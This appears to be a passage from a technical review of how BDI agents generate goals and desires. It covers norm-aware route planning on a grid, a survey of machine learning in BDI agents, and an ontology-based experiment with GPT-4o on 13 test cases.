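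In the demonstration, an agent had to cross a grid with a restricted traffic zone between it and its destination. Its plans contained nothing about the zone, and the shortest route went straight through it. When the norm banned entry only from step 11 onwards, the agent cut through part of the zone, left before the ban began and went round the rest, which was quicker than avoiding the zone altogether. When the norm applied only at the start, the agent stood still for six steps and then took the direct route.

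Possibilistic goal election couldn't have found these solutions because it checks only whether a goal is possible, and reaching the destination is possible whatever the norms are. Hübner and colleagues place BOID among the systems that look one action ahead, so a BOID agent might walk most of the way before discovering that it can't go on.

The simulation takes little computation because it follows only the agent's preferred option at each point, but the search for alternatives takes exponential time. The simulation also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, that the environment behaves predictably and that nobody else changes it. As defined, the simulation stops only at the goal or at a violation, so it would never end if the agent's preferred moves formed a loop. The published evidence consists of routes on this one grid. The destination comes from outside, as goals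 do in most BDI systems.

### Machine learning and language models

An agent could also learn what to want instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, but there has been very little work on this. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. Of these, 81 deal with belief representation, planning, or both. None uses machine learning for option generation, the step that the possibilistic rules carry out.

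A few of the papers use machine learning to *represent* desires. There are six according to the survey's text, but its table lists fifteen, ten of them based on language models. Much of the earlier work is about other agents' desires. For example, a neural network infers what someone wants from how they behave. This is useful for cooperation, but an agent that needs a goal of its own has no behaviour to infer it from.

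Many systems based on language models do not represent desires separately. The model reads a description of the situation and produces a plan, and its goals remain implicit in its internal numbers or in the text of its memory. Two systems from 2025, by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues, make the desires explicit. A person supplies the desires by telling the agent in ordinary language what to achieve, a language model interprets the request, and a conventional BDI agent looks for a suitable plan.

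Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided option generation because it has to be reliable, whereas a language model may invent options that make no sense. They recommend letting a language model propose options and a symbolic program check them. Possibilistic goal election could do part of this checking by rejecting any proposal that the agent's beliefs rule out. It couldn't reject a proposal that is possible but bad. The agent might also reject anything that its rules give it no desire for, but then the language model could add little that the rules didn't already support.

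*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to having a language model produce desires from beliefs. Its ontology, a formal vocabulary that programs can share, has 22 classes, including beliefs, desires, intentions and the mental processes that generate them. A belief can trigger a "desire process", which generates a desire, and the ontology records which belief motivated it. In one example, an agent's banking app reports that a woman called Ghadeh has requested 250 dollars. The agent forms the belief that she has made the request, which triggers a desire process that generates the desire to pay her.

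This record resembles the path from Dr. Gent's beliefs to his desires and makes it easy to look up why an agent wants something. But the ontology contains nothing like a desire-generation rule. It can express that the request led to a desire to pay or, equally well, to a desire to block Ghadeh's number. In the example, the language model GPT-4o derived the desire from the request.

Zuppiroli and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without the ontology in its prompt. They used 13 test cases based on a collection of everyday tasks, nine about detecting contradictions and four about describing mental states. With the ontology, the model found additional contradictions in two of the nine detection cases, and the results in the other seven were the same. One of the additional contradictions was an agent buying water filters while at work, though many people would consider it normal to do this during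 a lunch break.

The desires in the model's descriptions of mental states are also somewhat questionable. One description correctly included the fact that an agent can't check into a hotel while at home. It then gave the agent a desire to do something suited to its present location and an intention not to check in. A person at home who wanted to check into a hotel would normally set off for it. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from the effect of the prompt's wording. They also tested only one model, which is now well behind the best.

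SEMAS, a working platform for rule-based agents, used an early version of the ontology to turn about 100,000 facts about Italian researchers and their co-authors into beliefs. It then applied rules to find universities that would be advantageous for a given researcher to join. People had written those rules by hand, so here too the agents' aims came from a programmer.

The ontology deliberately allows an agent to have incompatible intentions and leaves other programs to detect the conflict. For example, an agent described in this vocabulary could intend to spend the same day both at the office and at the beach.
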